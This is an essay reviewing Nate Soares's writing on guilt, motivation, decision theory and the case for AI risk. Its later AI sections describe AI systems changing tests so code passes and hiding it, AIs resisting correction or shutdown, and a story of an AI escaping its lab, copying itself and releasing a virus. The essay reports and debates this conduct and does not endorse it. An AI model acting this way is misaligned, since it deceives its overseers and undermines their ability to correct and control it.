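These ideas could excuse too much. If a person can't stop halfway through a binge, and past failures are only information, it is hard to see what anyone could be blamed for. Soares adds to this worry in "There are no 'bad people'", where he says that calling someone bad can only be shorthand for disliking their goals or thinking they lack some skill.

*Where coulds go* offers part of an answer by moving responsibility to an earlier moment, when people can still plan around the limits they know they have. A man who can't refuse a fourth drink could still have left his car at home. By the third time he drives home drunk, he knows he can't refuse that drink, so he has less of an excuse than a man who honestly expected to stop at two.

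Soares also warns against excusing failure in advance. In "Have no excuses", he calls a prepared excuse "a license to fail", because people who have one ready will be tempted to use it. "There is no try" recommends refusing to use the word "try" about yourself for a few weeks. He grants that the word is useful, but a student who says "I'll try to be in bed by eleven" has already begun to imagine staying up later, while "I'll unplug the television at ten" gives her a specific action to take.

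"I'm only a monkey" can be an explanation or an excuse, depending on when she says it. It may help her find the cause if she says it the morning after, but if she says it at ten in the evening with the remote in her hand, she is giving herself permission. People easily confuse the two, and none of Soares's rules prevents this, but she can check whether anything changes the following week.

### Seeing that things are bad without feeling bad

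Replacing Guilt then turns from personal failings to the state of the world. In "See the dark world", Soares describes three characters who make bad news bearable. Carol convinces herself that she needn't worry about suffering far away. Dave fails a job interview and blames the interviewers. A fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Each works to make the situation seem tolerable, though not good, and so has less reason to change it.

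Soares wants people to stop doing this, and he thinks they can do so without becoming miserable if they separate a judgement about the world from the mood that seems to go with it. "Detach the grim-o-meter" makes this argument most clearly. It says that a sense of grimness helps people buckle down when the task in front of them gets hard, but is no use as a gauge of the whole planet. A doctor who knows that malaria will kill thousands of children this week may need to be grim during a difficult operation, but being grim at dinner won't save any of those children. Soares makes a similar point in "On Caring", that feelings can't keep up with large numbers, but here he welcomes that limit.

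Soares makes the same separation in three shorter pieces of advice. In "Choose without suffering", he says people must be able to choose bad "without qualm" when the only options are bad and worse. In "Simply locate yourself", he asks readers to notice whether some part of them is "willing the past to change", since they only learn from bad news where they already are. In "Come to your terms", he tells them to think through whatever is most painful to consider, work out exactly what is at stake, and make their peace with it. Suppose a charity director can keep only one of two clinics open. Following this advice, she faces the fact that patients will suffer either way, picks the clinic that helps more people, and doesn't punish herself afterward for a closure she couldn't prevent.

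A qualm is useful before the decision, when it might send her back to look for a donor who could keep both clinics open. After many such decisions, she might also stop noticing that the lesser evil is an evil. "Transmute guilt into resolve" offers a safeguard against this. When people pass a beggar, they look away, blame politicians or tell themselves that their money does more good abroad. Soares asks them to stay with the pain for a while, even if what they tell themselves is true, and turn it into determination. This is compatible with choosing without suffering if the pain is brief and leads to something, as the punch in the gut did when he saw his girlfriend's face.

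In discussing the beggar, Soares also concedes that guilt is a healthy reminder for people who want to help others and are doing nothing about it. This is hard to reconcile with the aim in Replacing Guilt of removing guilt-based motivation "entirely", unless the reminder is only meant to get them started.

### Confidence, desperation, recklessness and defiance

The last arc describes the drive Soares would replace guilt with. "Confidence all the way up" means trusting your ability to cope and to correct your mistakes, without being certain that any particular belief or plan is right. Soares says it makes him dive into new things while others worry about uncertainty. He estimates that eight of the ten most competent people he has met have some version of it. This is weak evidence that the confidence helps, because he doesn't say how common it is among people who dived in and failed, and because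 competence may produce the confidence.

Soares calls desperation, recklessness and defiance "dubious virtues" because each easily becomes a vice. He thinks desperation towards people damages relationships, but desperation towards a goal is vital. He warns against recklessness that comes from not caring what happens to you, from a group egging each other on or from being quick to anger. He praises only recklessness in pursuit of an external goal, which he finds rare. Defiance, as he describes it, is an automatic refusal to accept a broken world. A defiant person may weigh the options and wait, but doesn't consider whether to struggle. He admits that he doesn't know how to teach defiance.

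Desperation, recklessness and defiance are compatible in principle with the advice on rest. Somebody desperate to cure a disease in thirty years has good reason to sleep tonight, and a person defiantly committed to the fight can still choose when to take a day off. In practice, desperate people are bad judges of their own pace. The programmer on a Friday night is desperate too, and could easily read the praise of recklessness as permission to stay. The right pace also depends on how long the effort must last. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years can justify working harder than someone planning for thirty, though even a few years is far too long to go without rest.

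Soares tries to guard against misreading with what he calls the law of equal and opposite advice: for every person who needs some advice, another needs the reverse. He warns that the dark-world essays may not help people who respond to difficulty with despair. But readers must judge for themselves which advice they need, and an overworked person may well think they are lazy.

### What psychologists have found

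Soares relies almost entirely on introspection and on people he has advised, but psychologists have tested several related claims. *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (Breines and Chen, 2012) reports four experiments on compassion after failure. In one, fewer than a hundred students took a difficult vocabulary test and could then study for a second. The experimenters told some of them that many students struggle with such tests and that they shouldn't be too hard on themselves. These students studied for longer than those given a self-esteem boost or no message. In another experiment, students who wrote to themselves with kindness about something they had done wrong reported more desire to make amends. These findings are close to Soares's claim, but the experiments measured effects over minutes, while he writes about habits that last for years.

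*I Forgive Myself, Now I Can Study* (Michael Wohl, Timothy Pychyl and Shannon Bennett, 2010) followed 119 first-year students through two midterm exams. Students who forgave themselves for putting off work before the first exam procrastinated less before the second, apparently because they felt less bad. This fits Soares's spiral, but nobody assigned the students to forgive themselves, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as being less anxious to begin with.

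Other findings favour guilt, at least as psychologists use the word. They usually define guilt as feeling that one did something bad, and shame as feeling that one *is* bad. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, studied 476 jail inmates. Inmates who were more prone to guilt when they entered jail were less likely to reoffend in the year after their release. Proneness to shame had no such overall benefit, partly because inmates prone to shame tended to blame other people, and those who blamed others reoffended more. However, questionnaires that measure proneness to guilt often include questions about whether people would want to repair the harm, so they may measure good intentions as much as a painful feeling.

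People can also feel guilty while being compassionate towards themselves. In a 2016 experiment, Xue Wang, Zhansheng Chen and colleagues let students do an annoying task or pass it to someone else. Some of those who passed it on then wrote about themselves with compassion, and they found their own behaviour less acceptable than a comparison group did. This is evidence against the fear that self-compassion makes people complacent.

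The findings support Soares better if we translate his terms into those psychologists use. Guilt-based motivation, which involves feeling bad about oneself, is closer to what they call shame. The punch in the gut that he wants to keep is closer to their idea of guilt. The evidence conflicts with his view that lingering guilt is useless for everyone, since a lasting tendency to feel guilty may have helped keep some of those inmates out of jail.

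### Guilt and burnout among effective altruists

Soares began the series because he saw guilt as a common motive, "especially among effective altruists", as he wrote in April 2015. One Effective Altruism Forum reader who returned to the essay on working yourself ragged said it addressed a fairly common way for effective altruists to go wrong. The essays have also reached younger readers. LessWrong hosts an edition of *Failing with abandon* labelled for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented secondary-school students.

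The advice can also backfire. While Soares was still writing the series, three people told him that he had broken their motivation. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and the third found that guilt no longer motivated them. Soares replied that he had partly intended this, and that later essays would supply a replacement. That doesn't help someone who has lost one motive and doesn't yet have another, which suggests that people with urgent responsibilities should make the change gradually.

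Cotra defends guilt as a motive, but she agrees with part of this. She thinks constant self-criticism can be a kind of narcissism, and that too much guilt interferes with creativity, charisma and courage, which often achieve more than self-sacrifice. Guilt has given her some of the most painful experiences of her life, but she works well over forty hours a week and wouldn't choose to be someone who never felt guilty. She compares her position to that of a soldier who volunteered. Most people never enlist, but a volunteer who deserts still has something to feel guilty about. She also notes that she has only heard men insist that guilt is nothing but a hindrance.

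Her readers were similarly divided. One who had suffered extreme guilt said it had never made them better, while another found guilt motivating and attributed the disagreement largely to temperament. If the second reader is right, an effective altruist close to burnout should consider whether guilt has helped them in the past before deciding whether to give it up.

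## The decision theory posts and the argument about AI

In three posts on Minding Our Way, Soares turns from motivation to what makes a choice good. He wrote them after leaving Google for MIRI, and each opens with a note that "thoughts related to my job leaked into the blog" and that readers may want to skip the post. He wanted to learn how to build a machine that reasons reliably, and thought its builders would need to know which decision-making rules work.

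Decision theory is the study of such rules. The standard one in economics and philosophy is causal decision theory (CDT), which tells people to choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares sets it out as a procedure:

1. Draw a diagram of what causes what, and find your action and your payoff in it.
2. List the actions open to you.
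3. For each action, suppose that you take it regardless of anything else. Change whatever it causes, leave everything else alone, and work out the average payoff.
4. Take the action with the highest average.

### Palm surgery and the token trade

Soares first gives a case that CDT handles well. A fortune teller reads palms so accurately that nine out of ten people with a good fortune do well in life, and you can have surgery to get a luckier palm. Soares supposes that a good destiny is worth $100 and a bad one $10, that each is equally likely, and that surgery costs $10 and doesn't change your destiny. With surgery you end up with $90 or $0, an average of $45. Without it you get $100 or $10, an average of $55, so under CDT you should decline the surgery. Someone who mistook the correlation for control would expect surgery to give them a nine in ten chance of $90, worth $81, and would pay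 for a useless operation.

He then describes the token trade, his version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players sit in separate rooms, each with a token worth $100 to them and $200 to the other player. Each decides whether to give their token away, without communicating with the other.

| | They give | They keep |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | You get $200, they get $200 | You get $0, they get $300 |
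| **You keep** | You get $300, they get $0 | You get $100, they get $100 |

Keeping your token earns you $100 more than giving it away, whatever the other player does, so a CDT player keeps it. Two CDT players therefore get $100 each, when they could have had $200 each by giving. Soares does not object much to this result, because anyone facing a CDT player is better off keeping their token.

He objects to what CDT does when the other player is an exact copy of you. To remove any doubt that the two will choose alike, he suggests imagining a computer program that plays against a copy of itself. The program can then get only $200, if both copies give, or $100, if both keep, so it should obviously give. But a program that follows CDT keeps, because in step 3 it changes its own choice and leaves its copy's choice alone, as if one could give while the other kept. CDT has no way to take into account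 that the two choices must match even though neither causes the other.

### Newcomb's problem

Soares sees the same mistake in a famous puzzle that he explains in *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*. An alien called Ω predicts people extremely well and has played this game thousands of times without an error. It shows you two boxes, a closed one and a transparent one containing $1,000. You can take both or only the closed one. Ω put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Ω has already made its prediction and walked away.

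By CDT's reasoning, the million is either there or it isn't, and taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 in either case. People who reason this way get $1,000, while people who take one box get $1 million.

Defenders of CDT accept that they end up poorer, but say that Ω has chosen to reward irrational people. Soares agrees that a game can be unfair in this way. In one he invents, he checks which of two buttons your computer program will press, then gives $10 to everyone whose program presses the other one. You can't win that game whatever you choose, but anyone can win Newcomb's game by taking one box. He says that if defenders insist taking one box isn't "reasonable", he would rather succeed than be reasonable.

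A defender of CDT can agree that being the sort of person who takes one box was worth a million dollars yesterday, and that a follower of CDT would happily have taken a pill to become one. The defender can reply that it doesn't follow that leaving $1,000 behind today does any good. Soares is comparing ways of deciding, while the defender is comparing the acts that are still available.

### Whether most decisions are Newcomblike

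The problem matters mainly because it can arise without an alien. Soares calls a decision Newcomblike when others act on information about how you will choose, and you don't control that information. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, he claims that most decisions involving other people are like this. People form impressions of one another within moments, from faces, posture and tone of voice. When he needed half a dozen team leads at Google to approve a project, he tailored his pitch to what he expected each to like. He also knows two unreliable people who blame bad luck for their failure to hold down a job. Each unreliable act seems to them the best choice at the time, but they can't behave that way and still come across as reliable.

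His most detailed example is a job interview. A candidate who seems confident will get the job, worth $100,000, whether they then act boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems shy won't get it, and if they act boldly they will also be laughed at, which costs them $10. Once the interview has begun, timidity looks safer, because it saves the shy-seeming candidate $10 and costs the confident-seeming one nothing. But Soares adds that people who are going to be timid look shy beforehand and people who are going to be bold look confident, so the bold candidate gets $100,000 and the timid one gets nothing.

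The example depends on that last assumption. Suppose a nervous temperament makes people both look shy and act timidly. A nervous candidate who resolves in the waiting room to be bold will still look shy, and boldness will be no more use than palm surgery. Soares's definition allows for this by requiring that you would have leaked different information if you had been going to choose differently. It isn't clear that many first impressions meet this requirement, since an interviewer may be picking up a candidate's temperament rather than their plans.

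The information must also be accurate enough. Soares says that a correlation with the truth is "all we need to give CDT trouble", but in his own token trade a weak correlation isn't enough. Suppose the other player's choice matches yours with probability *q*, whichever you choose. Giving then earns you an average of 200*q* dollars, and keeping earns 100*q* + 300(1 − *q*), or 300 − 200*q*. Giving is better only when *q* is above 0.75. If *q* is 0.6, you can expect $120 from giving and $180 from keeping, so CDT's advice to keep is more profitable even when you treat your choice as evidence about the other player's. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05 percent of the time, because the million dollars is so much larger than the thousand.

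Soares concedes that people mostly do well in these situations, because they care about fairness, honour and their reputations. He also concedes that the leaked information often makes no real difference to what they get, and that a follower of CDT who knew the interview was coming would commit to being bold in advance. So he makes a good case that people constantly act on guesses about each other's choices, but a much weaker one that CDT often leads people to choose badly. The everyday advice still holds, since the easiest way to seem trustworthy is usually to be trustworthy. Paul Christiano's "Integrity for consequentialists" similarly recommends choosing as if everyone would know your choice.

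### Functional decision theory and a critic

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a replacement for CDT. Under their theory, you treat your decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results, counting its effects on everyone who computes or predicts the same function. Someone who follows it gives the token to a copy and takes one box from Ω, but refuses palm surgery because a palm doesn't contain a model of anybody's decisions.

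The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, and he later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers seldom target people they expect to refuse. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

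The theory gives this advice only if the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting. Suppose exposure would cost you the equivalent of a million dollars, and the blackmailer always blackmails people who would pay. A policy of refusing is then better only if the blackmailer mistakenly blackmails fewer than one refuser in a million. So people who follow the theory would hardly ever be in the position Schwarz describes. One of his readers similarly argued that the situations in which they do worse are rarer than those in which they do better. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime by following the theory, but he thinks a theory should also give good advice to the rare person who does end up in that position. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

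His technical objection is harder to answer. To compare two options, a follower of the theory must suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer it doesn't actually give. This is like supposing that seven is even, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement like that. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to reason from such suppositions, so the theory doesn't yet fully explain how to compare options.

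Schwarz also suggests getting cooperation without a new theory, by designing agents who follow CDT and care about others. In the token trade, if you value the other player's money as much as your own, you look only at the total, which is $400 if both give, $300 if one gives and $200 if neither does. Giving adds $100 whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. This may be the better solution for human beings, and it fits the rest of the blog, where Soares is mainly concerned with what people care about. It doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours, while Soares claims the opposite about everyday life. Soares's position is stronger for software, because anyone can copy a program exactly, and the copies may well have to deal with one another.

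### How much the blog argues about AI

Soares ended *Newcomblike problems are the norm* by promising a post about artificial agents. He planned to argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI using CDT would rewrite itself to use something else, and that this wouldn't fix all of CDT's flaws. He counts only three posts in the set in his note, so he seems not to have added the fourth.

An AI that expects to meet Ω next week can gain a million dollars by turning itself into a one-boxer today, because doing so will change Ω's prediction. CDT therefore recommends it. But if Ω examined the AI's program yesterday, rewriting the program today can't affect the prediction, so CDT gives the AI no reason to become a one-boxer.

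This would be a reason for AI researchers to study decision theory, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. The essays on guilt and care don't show it either. They mention human extinction as something worth preventing, and "The Stamp Collector" uses a robot only to make a point about human motives, so readers who want to know why Soares fears AI have to look beyond the blog.

### Four premises

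*On saving the world* recounts that before Soares read about AI risk, he already believed that little can hold back a strong intelligence and that society coordinates badly. He later accepted two more premises, that an AI will not have good values by default and that the whole future of humanity is at stake. Together, the four premises imply that a powerful AI would probably achieve its goals, that those goals would probably not match ours, and that people might build it anyway.

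The premise about values needs the most support, but Soares says only that he was a moral relativist. A relativist could still expect an AI that learned from human writing to pick up human values. And someone who believes in objective morality also has reason to worry, since an AI might know what is right and not care. Defending the premise requires looking at how people build AI.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) does this at length. Soares is a listed author, though his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger did most of the writing. *The Problem* says that developers "grow" modern AI systems instead of designing them. An automatic process adjusts a huge network of numbers until it behaves well in training, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is aiming at. Bensinger and colleagues expect the system to end up aiming at something that merely correlated with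 success in training. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar and fat when those were signs of good food, and now eat junk food.

Soares gave a more recent example at Harvard in March 2026, reported in The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). When programmers ask an AI to fix faulty code, it sometimes changes the tests so that the code passes. When they tell it not to, it apologises profusely, but sometimes changes the tests again and hides it better. This is good evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that such a system has a lasting goal it would pursue outside the task.

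*The Problem* argues that a system can't finish a difficult project in a changing world unless it keeps returning to its objective and finds ways round whatever blocks it. Developers want such systems because they are useful. But to a system with the wrong objective, people who try to correct it or switch it off are also obstacles. It needn't hate anyone or fear death to resist being switched off, because it can't finish the job if it isn't running.

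To support the premise that little can hold back a strong intelligence, Bensinger and his co-authors ask readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do, and so get through almost two hundred years of thinking every week. They accept that experiments would slow the scientists down, but expect the scientists to find ways to run fewer and quicker ones. On coordination, they point out that a cautious company can stop its own work but not its competitors'.

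MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively. That is high for an argument with several steps. If four independent premises each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 66 percent. To reach 90 percent overall, each would need to be more than 97 percent likely. MIRI can reply that the premises aren't independent and that there is more than one route to disaster. But the case for acting doesn't require a figure this high, since few people would board a plane with even a 10 percent chance of crashing. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI's leaders quote, has suggested telling governments that the risk over twenty years is 10 percent.

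In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence, an AI better than people at every mental task, would almost certainly end human life if someone built it with today's methods. They illustrate this with a story about an AI that escapes from its laboratory, secretly runs copies of itself and eventually releases a virus. Soares has since said he would expect a real one to act faster. Gioino reports that Soares compares his confidence to predicting a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure Carlsen will win but not which piece will deliver checkmate.

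### Whether developers can learn as they go

The most serious objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can watch what they are producing, fix faults in weak systems, and apply the lessons to stronger ones. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants AI development to go more slowly but believes AI can be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first.

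Bensinger and his co-authors answer that nobody can safely run the most important test. You can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Similarly, an AI that can't take over has every reason to behave well, whatever its goals, and developers would discover bad goals only when it was too late to fix them. This is a strong reason not to rely on good behaviour alone. Being able to inspect a system's goals directly would make this less worrying, but Soares told the Harvard audience that research on doing so is progressing too slowly to keep up. Much therefore depends on whether the dangerous faults appear, at least faintly, in systems that are still weak enough to correct.

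Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies to Amodei on different grounds. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. He would pause development now and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Soares's argument rules out that fallback, because if a superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, no country gains by building it first.

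Other critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Jon Bateman told Soares that many people regard talk of superintelligence as a story for investors. Soares answered that MIRI had been working on the problem since before those companies existed. That shows the worry didn't begin as marketing, but it isn't evidence that the companies will succeed in building superintelligence. Their results are better evidence. At Harvard, Soares showed headlines about AI systems winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

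### Soares's position in 2026

Soares wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, though he would keep self-driving cars, AI for medical research and even chatbots. A worldwide ban would take an extraordinary amount of coordination, but he came to fear AI partly because he believed that society coordinates badly. He argues that a ban would be easier to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, since advanced AI depends on specialised chips from a very fragile supply chain. When asked in October 2026 what he would do with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy that supply chain and refuse to sell any more chips.

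He would also support using force. According to Gioino, he thinks that countries should treat the danger as at least equal to that of nuclear weapons, which can't escape or make themselves more explosive. He could imagine favouring air strikes on data centres in Canada if a project there had a real chance of building a superintelligence. A country that acted on this would need to know how close a foreign project was to succeeding, and a mistake could start a war.

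Soares does not think disaster is inevitable, and he reminds audiences that the title of his book begins with "If". In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He found some hope even in this, because it demonstrated part of his argument in public and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm. When he talks about living with the danger, he sounds much as he did on the blog. He cites C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if the atomic bomb came, it should find people doing ordinary things such as playing tennis, not cowering. Soares's version is "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."
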